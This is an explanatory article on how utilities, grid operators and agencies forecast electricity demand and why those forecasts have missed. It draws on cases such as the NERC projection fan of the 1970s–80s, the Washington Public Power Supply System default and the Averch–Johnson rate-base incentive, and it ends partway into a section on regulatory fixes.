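# Why official forecasts misjudge fast, technology-driven changes in demand

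## How official forecasts of electricity demand are made and used

An electricity demand forecast is an estimate of how much power customers will draw from the grid in a future month, year or decade. Utilities, grid operators and government agencies publish these forecasts because grids store only a small part of the electricity they carry, and the plants and lines needed to meet demand must be built years in advance. Regulators, investors and engineers therefore act on a forecast long before anyone can check it.

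### Load, peak and energy

Load is the power that customers draw at a given moment, measured for a whole grid in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Peak demand is the highest load of a season or year. It largely determines how many plants and lines a region needs, because the system must be able to meet that load. PJM runs the grid and wholesale power market in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. Its summer peak reached 165 GW in 2006, which PJM still listed as the record in a 2025 description of its planning work.

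Annual energy is load added up over every hour of the year, and is what customers' meters measure. Americans used a record 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026).

The load factor, average load divided by peak load, relates total energy use to peak demand. PJM's January load forecast (PJM, 2026) puts energy use in 2026 at 856,075 gigawatt-hours and the summer peak at 156,373 MW. Spread over 8,760 hours, that energy is an average load of about 97,700 MW, so the load factor is 62%. The same calculation for 2036 gives 74%. The energy that PJM expects to add over the decade equals about 66,400 MW running in every hour of the year, slightly more than the 65,733 MW it expects to add to the summer peak. PJM therefore expects the new load, most of it from data centers, to run at nearly the same level day and night.

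A utility can be right that peak demand will grow but wrong that energy use will. In *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*, Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2016) compared the forecasts that twelve western US utilities made in the mid-2000s with what had happened by 2014. One of them, Sierra Pacific Power in Nevada, expected energy use to grow 1.4% a year and peak demand 1.7%. Actual energy use fell 0.9% a year, while peak demand rose 3.4%.

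### Who forecasts, and what rests on the numbers

In many US states, utilities that own both power plants and wires must file an integrated resource plan (IRP) with regulators. The plan starts with a forecast of electricity demand up to two decades ahead. The utility uses this forecast to decide which plants to build, how much power to buy from others and how much to spend on helping customers use less. Utilities may have reason to prefer a high forecast, because regulators let them earn a return on what they build.

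Grid operators forecast demand for whole regions. PJM uses its annual forecast to plan transmission lines and help decide how much capacity to buy at auction, Utility Dive reported. In these auctions, PJM pays plant owners to be available in a later year. The January 2026 forecast cut the expected summer peak for 2028 by 4,414 MW, or 2.6%, which reduced the load the next auction had to cover. In Texas, where ERCOT operates the grid for most of the state, expected load growth led the utility commission to approve three 765-kilovolt transmission paths in April 2025, a voltage new to the ERCOT grid, according to NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026).

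The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the continental United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. US law requires it to assess periodically whether supply will be adequate. It combines ten-year forecasts from utilities and regional planners and identifies the areas where it expects shortfalls. It does not order plants to be built, but its findings go to federal energy regulators and the Secretary of Energy.

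The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Energy Department, publishes the *Annual Energy Outlook*, which governments, companies and trade associations use in their planning. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes a similar report for the world, the *World Energy Outlook*.

These forecasts depend on one another, although different organizations publish them. PJM gets its data on household and office equipment from the consulting firm Itron, which derives them from EIA's outlook. PJM's economic forecast comes from Moody's Analytics, and EIA's economic growth rates come from a model by S&P Global. NERC adds PJM's result to everyone else's, so if PJM and NERC agree about the mid-Atlantic states, they are reporting the same estimate. About three quarters of the utilities that Carvallo and colleagues studied also took their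 economic and population forecasts from outside suppliers. Most of those forecasts were proprietary, so regulators could not examine them.

### Four methods

Trend extrapolation is the oldest method. The forecaster extends past growth, usually at a constant percentage rate. This can work well over short periods, but the method does not include the causes of growth, so the forecaster cannot use it to see when a cause is about to disappear. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, describe how the engineer Chauncey Starr extrapolated the rising share of US energy used to make electricity. The trend pointed to 50% by 2000, but the actual share was 33%.

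Econometric models use equations instead of a trend line. An analyst estimates from past data how demand moved with income, prices, population and weather, then feeds in forecasts of those variables. About half of the twelve western utilities reported such an estimate for price, and in every case a 10% price rise would cut use by only 1% to 2%. The method's weakness is that it assumes the old relationships will hold. Craig and colleagues cite a 1979 forecast of total US energy use in 2000 by the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson. Their assumed prices for oil and electricity turned out about right, but they overestimated consumption by more than 60% because the economy became more energy-efficient than the historical data implied.

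End-use models estimate demand from the bottom up, using the number of households, the share that own an appliance such as an air conditioner, and the power each one uses. This lets forecasters anticipate saturation. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, and the state's energy commission correctly concluded that growth would slow. The method fails when people start using devices that the model doesn't list. The household list in PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026) runs from furnaces to freezers and ends with "miscellaneous", a category for everything else. That category's share of household use that does not depend on weather has grown from about a fifth in 1998 to about half now.

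Forecasters estimate demand from large loads, single customers big enough to forecast one by one, by adding up their requests. The utility asks these customers what they plan to connect and when. Errors come from the customers' plans and from counting the same load twice. Carvallo and colleagues note that industrial customers commonly tell a utility that they intend to arrive or expand but rarely warn that they are about to close. PJM treats a request as "firm" if the customer has made a binding commitment to take service or the utility has committed to build for it, and reduces the other requests to allow for their uncertainty. It also left out industrial loads that two utility groups, AEP and FirstEnergy, had asked it to add, because its economic variables already covered that growth.

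Most working forecasts, including PJM's, combine these methods. Whether the added complexity helps is unsettled. Craig and colleagues cite a review of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982 in which econometric techniques were no more accurate than trend lines and judgment. Carvallo and colleagues found somewhat smaller errors among utilities with more complex models, but they studied only twelve utilities, and of the two with the smallest errors, Puget Sound Energy had a complex model and NorthWestern Energy had a simple one.

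### Forecasts, projections and plans

Strictly, a forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. NERC describes the demand figures it collects as typically "50/50" forecasts, meaning that actual demand is equally likely to be higher or lower. A conditional projection is a claim about what would happen if certain assumptions held. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* makes projections of this kind. Its central case projects energy markets through 2050 under the laws and regulations in force in December 2025. EIA used to call this the Reference case but now calls it the "Counterfactual Baseline" and tells readers not to regard it as the most likely case.

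An outcome far from a 50/50 forecast is direct evidence against it, but when a conditional projection misses, the agency can answer that the assumed conditions did not hold. NERC writes that its projections are "not predictions of what will happen," yet it also gives each one an even chance of being exceeded, which is a testable prediction.

Planners include a safety margin, called the reserve margin, which is the capacity they expect to have at the peak minus the forecast peak, as a percentage of the forecast peak. ERCOT's target is 13.75%, and PJM's requirements for the next few years range from 18.6% to 26.3%. Most areas set the margin so that supply should fall short on about one day in ten years. Because the margin is separate from the demand forecast, a utility that buys 15% more capacity than its forecast peak has not forecast 15% more demand.

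The margin covers heat waves, cold snaps and plant breakdowns, but gives much less protection against a wrong growth rate. At PJM, for example, analysts run the forecast through 403 weather scenarios, made by shifting 31 years of past weather across the days of the week. They take the median peak as the "50/50" forecast and the 90th percentile as the "90/10" forecast, which is used for emergency studies. Only weather varies across the scenarios, so the range between the two figures leaves out the chance that the economic forecast is wrong or that half the expected data centers never open.

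### How to measure error

The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. PJM's 2025 forecast put data center load in Virginia's Dominion zone at 4,970 MW for the July peak, about six months ahead. The actual load was 5,563 MW, according to the accuracy report that PJM (2026) released in May. The error was therefore −593 MW, or −11% of the outcome.

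A single error cannot show whether a forecaster tends to forecast too high or too low. Suppose forecaster A misses by +50, −60, +40 and −30 MW in four years, and forecaster B by +40, +50, +30 and +60 MW, where a plus sign means the forecast was too high. Ignoring the signs, both miss by 45 MW on average. With the signs, A's errors average zero and B's average +45 MW. B's forecasts are biased while A's are only scattered, so only B's customers pay for surplus plants year after year.

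Carvallo and colleagues used two measures that show whether forecasts were too high or too low. The first adds up a utility's yearly errors and divides by its total actual load. The results ranged from −2% for NorthWestern Energy to 19% for Portland General Electric. The second compares forecast with actual average annual growth. Public Service Company of New Mexico had the worst error on this measure, 3.6 percentage points a year, but its summed error was only 7%. Checking a single end year is even riskier. Craig and colleagues point out that a 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future was about right for US energy use in 1980 because its projections were too low for the 1960s and too high for the 1970s. Its middle projection for 2000 was more than a third too high.

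Eleven of the twelve western utilities overestimated energy growth. If their errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of eleven or more overestimates would have been 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3%. But the errors were not independent, so this low probability does not prove bias. The 2008 recession hit all twelve utilities, and one shared shock can push every error in the same direction even if no forecaster is biased.

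A better test is to back-test the same forecasters' yearly editions, or vintages, by comparing each one with what happened. If the forecasts keep missing in the same direction after the shock has become visible, the errors can fairly be called systematic. Carvallo and colleagues found this pattern among utilities, which lowered their forecasts after the recession but kept overestimating growth, mostly because they expected a quick recovery. But successive vintages often cover the same future years, so ten that miss the same slowdown are much weaker evidence than ten separate misses.

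### Growth rates, compounding and lead time

If a utility has a peak demand of 1,000 MW and demand grows at 7% a year, the peak reaches 1,000 × 1.07¹⁰ = 1,967 MW after ten years. At 2% a year it reaches 1,000 × 1.02¹⁰ = 1,219 MW. The further ahead the utility has to commit itself, the larger this gap becomes.

| Years ahead | Peak at 7% growth | Peak at 2% growth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,145 MW | 1,040 MW | about 105 MW |
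| 5 | 1,403 MW | 1,104 MW | about 300 MW |
| 10 | 1,967 MW | 1,219 MW | about 750 MW |

Errors in the forecast growth rate matter because lead times, the years between deciding to build something and its coming into service, are usually longer than two years. In its 2026 forecast, PJM highlights 2028 for its capacity auction and 2031 for its transmission study, and a large power plant can take a decade. If a utility could add capacity within two years, an ordinary 15% reserve margin would cover the gap, and the next year's forecast could correct the mistake.

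Suppose the utility plans ten years ahead for 7% growth, adds a 15% margin, and builds up to 2,262 MW. If growth turns out to be 2%, its capacity exceeds its peak by 86% instead of 15%, and someone has to cover the stranded cost, which is the money spent on plants that weren't needed. If the utility instead plans for 2% growth with the same margin, it aims to have 1,402 MW in the tenth year. If growth turns out to be 7%, load passes that figure in the fifth year.

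In either case, the utility could revise its forecast every year, but it could easily change only the projects it had not yet started. As a group, the western utilities added about as much capacity as they had planned, although load grew more slowly than they had forecast. Part of the new capacity replaced about 2.5 GW of retiring plants. When capacity is short, planners have to rely on existing plants. NERC reports that Saskatchewan, where large industrial customers are raising demand, is postponing plant retirements and restarting coal units that it had recently shut down.

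## Forecasts that assumed fast growth would continue, 1962–1985

Around 1970, many American utilities expected demand to grow 7% a year, the higher rate in the ten-year example above. Utilities in the Pacific Northwest had seen regional demand grow at that rate and assumed that growth would continue through the decade, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983).

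Fast growth also hid mistakes. A utility with 20% more capacity than it needs grows into the surplus in under three years if demand rises 7% a year, but needs more than nine years at 2%. D. V. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a report for the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), notes that utilities that overbuilt in the high-growth years had excess capacity only temporarily. Forecasts that were too high therefore cost utilities little, and planners had little reason to question the growth rate.

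### The nuclear program and its demand curve

In March 1962 President Kennedy asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of nuclear power, to reassess the technology's role in the economy. The Commission sent him its report, *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), that November. It expected nuclear plants to compete on cost by 1968 in regions where other fuels were expensive, and argued that the country would need more efficient reactors to meet "rapidly growing national demands for electrical power".

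A Commission forecast from the same year covered the period to 2000. Its analysts extended the historical growth of electricity use, assumed that nuclear plants would supply a rising share, and used optimistic estimates of the plants' cost. Craig and colleagues write that the Commission designed the forecast to sell nuclear plants, and that its optimism led utilities to subsidize early nuclear orders, often with government help.

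The Commission had a motive to forecast high, but forecasters without that motive also assumed that fast growth would continue. The last official US energy forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, by Dupree and West, extended growth of 3.6% a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades, and put total energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules. Actual use was about 103 exajoules. Starr, whose electricity trend line overshot, also assumed that national output would keep growing at its old rate and that energy use would keep its old relationship to output.

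In 1973 Arab oil exporters stopped selling to the United States. Fuel prices rose, the economy slowed, and in 1974 electricity use stopped growing for the first time in more than a generation. A second oil shock followed in 1979.

### The NERC fan

NERC, which adds up the utilities' ten-year forecasts, has published the totals every year since 1974. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) reported in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* that these projections had proved too high and that NERC had lowered the growth rate each year. On one chart, the projections spread out like a fan because each starts a year later and climbs less steeply than the one before. NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* gives the rates from the 1977 edition on.

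| Edition | Projected growth over the next ten years (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7 |
| 1978 | 5.2 |
| 1979 | 4.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 |
| 1981 | 3.4 |
| 1982 | 3.0 |
| 1983 | 2.8 |
| 1984 | 2.5 |
| 1985 | 2.2 |

Over ten years, the 1977 rate would have raised demand by 74%, and the 1985 rate by 24%.

*Long-term electric utility capacity and demand projections* reports that NERC's 1984 forecast was for growth of 2.5% a year in summer peak demand and 2.7% in annual energy use. A year later, the figures were 2.2% and 2.4%. The distinction matters because peak demand and energy use grew at different rates in these years. The National Academies' *Measures of Economic Growth and of Electricity Demand* shows that the summer peak grew 2.9% a year from 1979 to 1983, while energy use grew only 1.0%. In 1984, preliminary figures show that energy use rose 4.5% and the peak 0.7%. Over the five years,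 the peak grew about 2.5% a year and energy use about 1.7%, compared with the 4.7% forecast in NERC's 1979 edition. If that forecast was for the peak, it was about 11% too high after five years.

*NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball*, published in Public Utilities Fortnightly, compared the editions since 1983 with later demand and found that NERC had instead underestimated the growth of the summer peak in every period that could be checked. Nelson and colleagues' finding that the projections were too high therefore best fits the editions before 1983.

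### Whether forecasters should have done better

A large error does not by itself show that a forecaster did a bad job, since nobody could have predicted the date of the oil embargo from past data. Nelson and colleagues therefore compared NERC's published projections with benchmark forecasts from simple models that represented well-established techniques. If a simple model would have adjusted to slow growth sooner than the utilities did, using only the data available at the time, then the utilities missed something they could have found. If the model would have missed by as much, past data held no clear warning. Nelson and colleagues offered the comparison as only a partial answer, and also discussed how planners can cope with uncertainty through decision analysis, which means weighing each choice against several possible futures.

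The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organization, sponsored a similar retrospective, *NERC summary load forecasts*, on the editions from 1974 to 1983. It suggests that the industry was too optimistic because the economy slowed unexpectedly and because utilities either did not expect higher electricity prices to last or did not recognize how strongly customers would respond to them.

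How much blame the utilities deserve depends on which of these causes mattered most. Forecasters could not have predicted the recession with a better model of electricity demand, but they could have found an error in the model's estimate of how customers respond to price if they had looked for it.

According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, Seattle commissioned a study called *Energy 1990* to settle a lawsuit by an environmental group. *Energy 1990*, released in January 1976, predicted that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive and that conservation could reduce the number of new plants. The region's utilities were then forecasting growth of nearly 5% a year. They assumed that customers would pay for electricity whatever it cost, because Northwest rates were the lowest in the country. In July 1976, Seattle's city council turned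 down a 10% share in two nuclear plants.

National forecasters were also changing their views. In *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, Joskow (2003) reviewed two 1979 studies, one led by Sam Schurr and the other by Hans Landsberg. The Schurr team expected energy use to grow more slowly than before because of higher prices and improved efficiency, and the Landsberg team reached similar conclusions. Joskow judges that both have "stood the test of time very well". NERC's 1979 edition still forecast growth of 4.7%.

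Such forecasts were rare. Craig and colleagues marked actual US energy use in 2000 on a Department of Energy chart that summarized dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, and it fell at the bottom of the range. They name one exception, a scenario by the energy analyst Amory Lovins, which the department had left out. Government agencies, universities and companies had nearly all overestimated demand, as the utilities had, so the utilities' own interests cannot fully explain the error.

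How much price contributed to the slowdown is unresolved. Hudson found that the average price of electricity, after inflation, rose little after 1970 and stayed well below its 1960 level, although industrial customers paid more. Hudson gives more weight to better information for consumers, new pricing methods and efficiency standards. But price could still have contributed, because falling real prices in the 1960s had encouraged people to use more electricity, and that encouragement ended once prices stopped falling.

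Craig and colleagues also cite a test by Sanstad and others of energy forecasting models from 1980. The models match actual consumption in 2000 only if they are given prices several times higher than the real ones, because people saved far more energy at the prices they paid than the models allowed. Sanstad and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' treatment of technology as unable to improve in response to economic conditions. Underestimating the response to prices was the more avoidable of EPRI's two price mistakes, though it was hard to correct with data from decades when energy had been getting cheaper.

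### Slow learning about a trend break

Forecasters who have no theory of why growth has slowed will still notice it after a while. A simple rule describes how they might learn:

next forecast = old forecast + k × (actual growth − old forecast)

Here k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the latest error that the forecaster corrects. If k = 1, the forecaster copies last year's growth rate, and if k = 0, the forecast never changes.

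If growth drops from 7% to 2.5% and stays there, and k is 0.25, the first revision gives 7 + 0.25 × (2.5 − 7) = 5.9%. The next four give 5.0%, 4.4%, 3.9% and 3.6%. Five years after the drop, the forecast is still more than a percentage point too high. A utility that used the 5.9% figure to plan ten years ahead would prepare for a peak 38% higher than the actual one.

A larger k would have been quicker here, but it also gives more weight to growth in a single year, which is a poor guide to the trend. Hudson reproduces estimates by the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, of what moved US electricity sales from year to year. Weather alone took 1.4 percentage points off growth in 1989 and added 1.7 in 1991. Sales grew 4.9% in 1988 and 1.8% in 1990. With k = 1, a forecaster would have projected ten-year growth of 61% from the 1988 figure and 20% from the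 1990 figure. Most of the difference came from weather and the business cycle, so no utility could have planned power plants using such forecasts.

A low k makes forecasts steadier. If yearly growth scatters at random around a steady trend, forecasts made with this rule scatter √(k/(2 − k)) times as much as the data, which is 38% as much for k = 0.25. But with that k, the forecaster takes more than two years to correct half of a lasting change. The best k depends on how often the trend shifts compared with how noisy the data are. The trend hardly shifted in the 1950s and 1960s, so a low k worked well for two decades, and some forecasters still expected 7% growth to come back after 1974. Landsberg, looking back on an energy study he had led in 1963, wrote that "one is a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

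Official revisions in the 1970s were about this slow. In 1975, after the embargo, Dupree lowered the forecast of US energy use in 2000 from 201 to 172 exajoules, which closed about 30% of the gap to the eventual figure. The rule also roughly fits the NERC editions. Starting from 5.7% in 1977, with true growth of 2.5% and a k of 0.31, it gives 3.0% in 1982, which matches NERC's forecast. The fit is worse between those years. The rule gives 4.7% in 1978 and 3.6% in 1980, while NERC forecast 5.2% and 4.0%, so the utilities at first lowered their forecasts even more slowly than the rule implies.

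Slow learning does not explain what happened when growth picked up. NERC reduced its forecast again although demand had revived in the second half of 1983. According to *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand*, a trade-press article of the time, utilities attributed the surge to weather and may have overlooked the fall in real electricity prices. In 1985 NERC projected that energy use would grow 2.4% a year, and over the next five years it grew 2.9%. A slow learner with k = 0.25 would have raised the forecast to about 2.8% by 1990, but NERC had lowered it to 2.0%. Hudson points out that utilities by then had a reason to forecast low, because regulators had begun refusing to let them charge customers for unneeded plants.

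### Cancelled nuclear plants

Correcting a forecast late costs the most when plants take years to build. A nuclear plant took 8 to 14 years to build and cost more than $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (1984). Unless regulators made an exception, the utility could not recover any of that money from customers until the plant was running. So utilities that ordered plants in the early 1970s, expecting demand to double in a decade, were still borrowing to build them when growth had fallen to a third of that rate.

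Utilities outside the Northwest had cancelled 14 proposed nuclear plants by 1974 and 26 by 1976, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Orders for new plants had stopped by the 1980s. Lower demand forecasts were one cause, along with stress in financial markets in 1974 and problems with siting and licensing. People in the industry disagreed at the time about how much each had contributed.

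The best-documented failure was in Washington State. In 1968 the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams, and its customers announced a plan for 20 nuclear plants, two coal plants and new hydropower by 1990. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of public utilities, set out to build five of the nuclear plants.

The demand forecasts behind the plan came from a committee of the region's utilities. Many small utilities had no forecasters, so Bonneville forecast for them. The utilities passed these numbers to the committee, which added them up and reported the total to Bonneville as the region's forecast. Bonneville was therefore partly getting back its own estimates. In the early 1970s, forecasting mostly meant extending the growth of the previous two or three years.

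In June 1976 Bonneville warned its customers that it might not be able to meet growth in their demand by the mid-1980s. The next month, 88 utilities signed contracts to pay for plants 4 and 5 even if the plants were never finished. Just before the deadline for signing, a consultants' report had told Bonneville that conservation could cost as little as one-sixth as much as the same amount of nuclear power. Bonneville held back the report until October and then attacked it.

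The committee's initial forecast for 1981–82 exceeded actual use of 15,105 MW by more than 4,000 MW, according to the magazine Financial History (2022). Plants 4 and 5 together would have supplied 2,500 MW.

Investors could not easily see that forecast growth kept falling. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the bonds that paid for the two plants. Its *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) found that, while the Supply System was selling the bonds, each new forecast showed less growth than the one before, and actual use was lower still. The Supply System's documents for investors gave only the latest forecast, did not mention the decline, and always showed a coming shortage.

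### Forecast error and cost overruns

The same five plants also went far over budget, a problem easily confused with the forecasting error. The estimated cost of all five rose from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The SEC staff found that the figure for plants 4 and 5 alone rose from $2.25 billion to almost $12 billion. Managers called their budgets "tight but attainable", but according to the Supply System's own risk analysis, the budgets for the 1981 fiscal year had only a 20% chance of being enough. The Supply System did not disclose this when it sold bonds for plants 4 and 5 that July. Builders worked while engineers were still designing, then had to tear out and redo finished work. Delay also raised costs because the Supply System borrowed to pay interest on its earlier borrowing. By the last bond sale for plants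 4 and 5, in March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar borrowed went to interest.

Planners expected Plant 2 to cost $465 million, but it cost $3.2 billion, almost seven times as much. Customers paid for the overrun, but they have received power from the plant since it opened in 1984, and Bonneville still buys all of its output.

Plants 4 and 5 would have been surplus even if they had been built on budget. By October 1981 Bonneville had privately concluded that the region would not need them until the 1990s.

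The overruns also made the demand forecasts worse. Bonneville spread the cost of plants 1, 2 and 3 over all the power it sold. It raised its rates by 107% in December 1979 and three more times by November 1983, when they were more than six times their 1979 level. Customers responded by using less. The San Francisco Fed blames this sequence for the whole gap between the 7% growth that the utilities had expected for 1970 to 1980 and the actual 4%. But although Bonneville raised rates once in the mid-1970s because of overruns, the very large increases began only in December 1979, so they can explain little of the shortfall before 1980. They better explain why forecasters then cut the expected growth rate for 1980 to 2000 to 2%.

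A shortage of money ended plants 4 and 5. At the last bond sale, in March 1981, plant 4 was 16% complete and plant 5 was 11% complete. In May new budgets added $4.16 billion to their cost, and the Supply System stopped construction. The underwriters would keep selling bonds only if the utilities began paying half the interest, and the utilities refused. The Supply System cancelled both plants in January 1982.

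The more specific cause of the default was a June 1983 ruling by the Washington Supreme Court that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign the contracts. Courts released the other utilities as well. That August the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default up to then. According to the ruling, repaying the bonds with interest would have cost about $7.2 billion. The forecast error and the overruns caused the loss, but because of the ruling, bondholders bore it instead of the utilities' customers.

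Plants 1 and 3 had the same builder and the same demand forecasts, and they also had overruns. The Supply System suspended work on them when they were 65% and 76% complete and abandoned them in 1994. Their bondholders lost nothing, because Bonneville had agreed to repay the debt whether or not the plants ran. In 2020 Bonneville paid $592 million on the debt for plants 1, 2 and 3, including $87 million for plants 1 and 3. The last payment is due in 2044.

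## Incentives to forecast high and the rules meant to correct them, 1978–2014

The Washington Public Power Supply System had no shareholders, so a wish for profit cannot explain its members' high forecasts. But investor-owned utilities serve three quarters of US customers, according to *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025), and critics have long suspected that these companies forecast high because doing so is profitable. Planners with no stake in profits can also have good reason to forecast high, because running short of power usually does more harm than having too much.

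### Profit from a larger rate base

A state commission sets an investor-owned utility's prices in a proceeding called a rate case. The utility recovers operating costs the commission considers reasonable, such as fuel and wages, but makes no profit on them. It earns its profit on the rate base, which is the plants, wires and other capital it owns. The commission lets it collect a percentage of the rate base each year to pay interest to lenders and a return to shareholders. Lenders' interest rates are on record, but nobody can observe the return that shareholders require, so the commission has to estimate it. If the estimate is too low, the utility can't raise money, so the commission has a reason to err on the high side.

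In *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, a RAND Corporation paper, Averch and Johnson (1962) showed that a monopoly limited to a fixed return on its capital has an incentive to use more capital than it needs to produce its output at the lowest cost. Economists call this bias the Averch–Johnson effect. Such a monopoly also has a reason to expand into other regulated markets, even at a loss. Averch and Johnson applied their analysis to telephone and telegraph companies.

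Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion plant, the commission allows a 10% return, and investors would have supplied the money for 8%. In the first year the utility earns a return of $100 million, of which investors require only $80 million. The other $20 million is extra profit. This profit shrinks as the plant depreciates, because the utility earns a return only on the value it has not yet recovered. If the utility writes the plant off evenly over 40 years, the extra profit adds up to $410 million, worth about $175 million on the day the plant opens.

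If the utility meets the same demand by buying power from another company or paying customers to insulate their homes, it usually recovers only what it spends. It therefore gives up the $175 million, even if the alternative is cheaper for customers. The incentive to build depends on the gap between the return the commission allows and the return investors require. If investors required 12% and the commission still allowed 10%, the plant would lose shareholders $20 million in its first year, and the utility would do better not to build.

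Averch and Johnson's model does not include demand forecasts, but a utility has to persuade the commission that it needs a plant, usually with a forecast of rising peak demand. RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, writes in *The Billion-Dollar Costs of Forecasting Electricity Demand* that once the utility has justified the investment this way, it earns its return even if the plant rarely runs.

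Shareholders gain from unneeded plants only to the extent that the return exceeds what they could have earned elsewhere. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (2019), an advocacy group that favors local ownership of energy, estimated in *Customers Pay When Big Utilities Make Big Errors In Electricity Forecasts* that building $3.2 billion of unneeded gas plants could bring a utility $320 million in additional profit. That is the whole 10% return. With an 8% cost of capital, the gain in the first year would be $64 million.

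The university lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect* explain that, in the formal model, the distortion shrinks as the allowed return rises, although people often assume the opposite. Suppose a monopoly has an 8% cost of capital and can collect $100 million a year after paying its operating costs. At an allowed return of 10%, it needs $1 billion of capital to be entitled to all of that money, and its extra profit is $20 million. At 9%, it needs $1.11 billion, so it holds more capital, although its extra profit falls to $11 million. At 8%, it makes no extra profit whatever it builds and has no reason to keep costs down.

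Dunkle Werner and Jarvis tested the effect with four decades of rate cases from all major US electric and gas utilities. They estimated that commissions had allowed shareholders returns one to five percentage points above the cost of equity over the past three decades, depending on the benchmark. Comparing each utility with itself over time, they found that its capital grew by 3–4% when this gap widened by one percentage point. This result fits the arithmetic of the $1 billion plant better than it fits the formal model, in which a higher return leads to less capital.

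The result is the best recent evidence for the effect, which economists had considered weakly supported, but it has little bearing on demand forecasts. The extra electric investment went more into local distribution grids than into power plants or transmission lines, and forecasts of regional peak demand mainly justify plants and transmission. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that customers overpaid $7 billion a year, most of it because of the higher return itself and only a modest part because of the additional capital.

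### Unequal costs of error

A shortage can cause blackouts, while a surplus means that customers pay for idle equipment. Suppose a planner's best estimate of peak demand is 1,000 MW, and each missing megawatt costs three times as much as a spare one. The uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 MW, so demand has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 900 and 1,100 MW.

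Suppose a planner has provided for 1,000 MW and there is a 50% chance that customers will need one more megawatt. Adding it saves 3 units of cost if it is needed and wastes 1 unit if it stands idle. The expected saving is 1.5 and the expected waste is 0.5, so the planner should add it. The chance that the next megawatt will be needed falls as the total rises. At about 1,067 MW, that chance is 25% and the expected saving (0.25 × 3) equals the expected waste (0.75 × 1), so the planner should stop.

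That level is the 75th percentile of possible demand, the level that demand has a 75% chance of staying below. The general rule is:

best percentile = cost of a missing MW / (cost of a missing MW + cost of a spare MW)

If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus of the same size, the plan with the lowest expected cost has a 3/(3 + 1) = 75% chance of covering demand. Its expected cost of error is about a fifth lower than that of providing exactly 1,000 MW, but it produces a surplus three times out of four. An outsider who checked only the outcomes would think the planner kept overbuilding.

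The right amount of caution depends on the cost ratio and the standard deviation. If a missing megawatt costs ten times as much as a spare one, the best plan is about 1,134 MW. If the ratio stays at three but the standard deviation doubles, it is about 1,135 MW. The ratio depends on growth, because a spare megawatt costs little if rising demand will absorb it in two years and much more if demand stays flat. Planners who kept the habits of a fast-growing system after growth slowed would have been too cautious even by their own reasoning. Customers pay for most idle plants, while the public blames the utility for blackouts, so a utility may also treat shortages as more expensive than its customers would.

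None of this justifies raising the forecast itself. An honest planner would publish 1,000 MW as the forecast and 1,067 MW as the plan. If the utility instead publishes 1,067 MW as its forecast and adds a 15% reserve margin, it aims for 1,228 MW of capacity rather than 1,150 MW. Some of the extra 78 MW may be sensible, but outsiders can't judge how much unless the utility reports the 67 MW separately.

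Engineers who forecast demand hours or days ahead face the same problem. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) describes training models with a penalty that is larger for forecasting too low than for forecasting too high. A model trained this way can appear to reduce the reserves needed only because its whole forecast is inflated. The paper therefore adds penalties for bias and for how often the central forecast is too high.

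### Telling the motives apart

Both motives lead to too much capacity, so a record of overestimates can't show which one caused them. But the motives imply different patterns across utilities and over time.

| Evidence | If utilities want a larger rate base | If planners fear shortages |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Investor-owned utilities forecast higher than city-owned ones | Both forecast high |
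| Allowed return | Forecasts rise when it moves further above the cost of capital | It makes no difference |
| Source of new supply | Utilities favor plants that they will own | Purchased power or lower demand will do as well |
| Uncertainty | It matters little | Plans rise further above the middle estimate when demand is harder to predict |

Comparing owners is probably the clearest of these tests, because city-owned utilities fear blackouts but have no shareholders to reward. Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram used a similar design in *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, which compares how efficiently power plants used fuel and labor before and after some states opened their wholesale markets to competition. Publicly owned plants, which the reforms hardly touched, improved least. Researchers could apply the same comparison to forecasts.

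A forecaster with neither motive can also overestimate for years. The consulting firm Brattle describes work by Ahmad Faruqui, Josephine Duh and Ingrid Rohmund on why purely econometric models forecast too high. Such models need long histories of data, which many efficiency programs and standards are too new to have. The three economists combined an econometric model with an end-use model that includes the newer programs, and tried the combination at Public Service Company of New Mexico. That utility had used one of the simpler models and had the worst growth forecast of the twelve western utilities.

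### Refused costs and required plans

Regulators have tried to correct the incentives by making utilities pay for unneeded plants and requiring them to justify their plans in advance.

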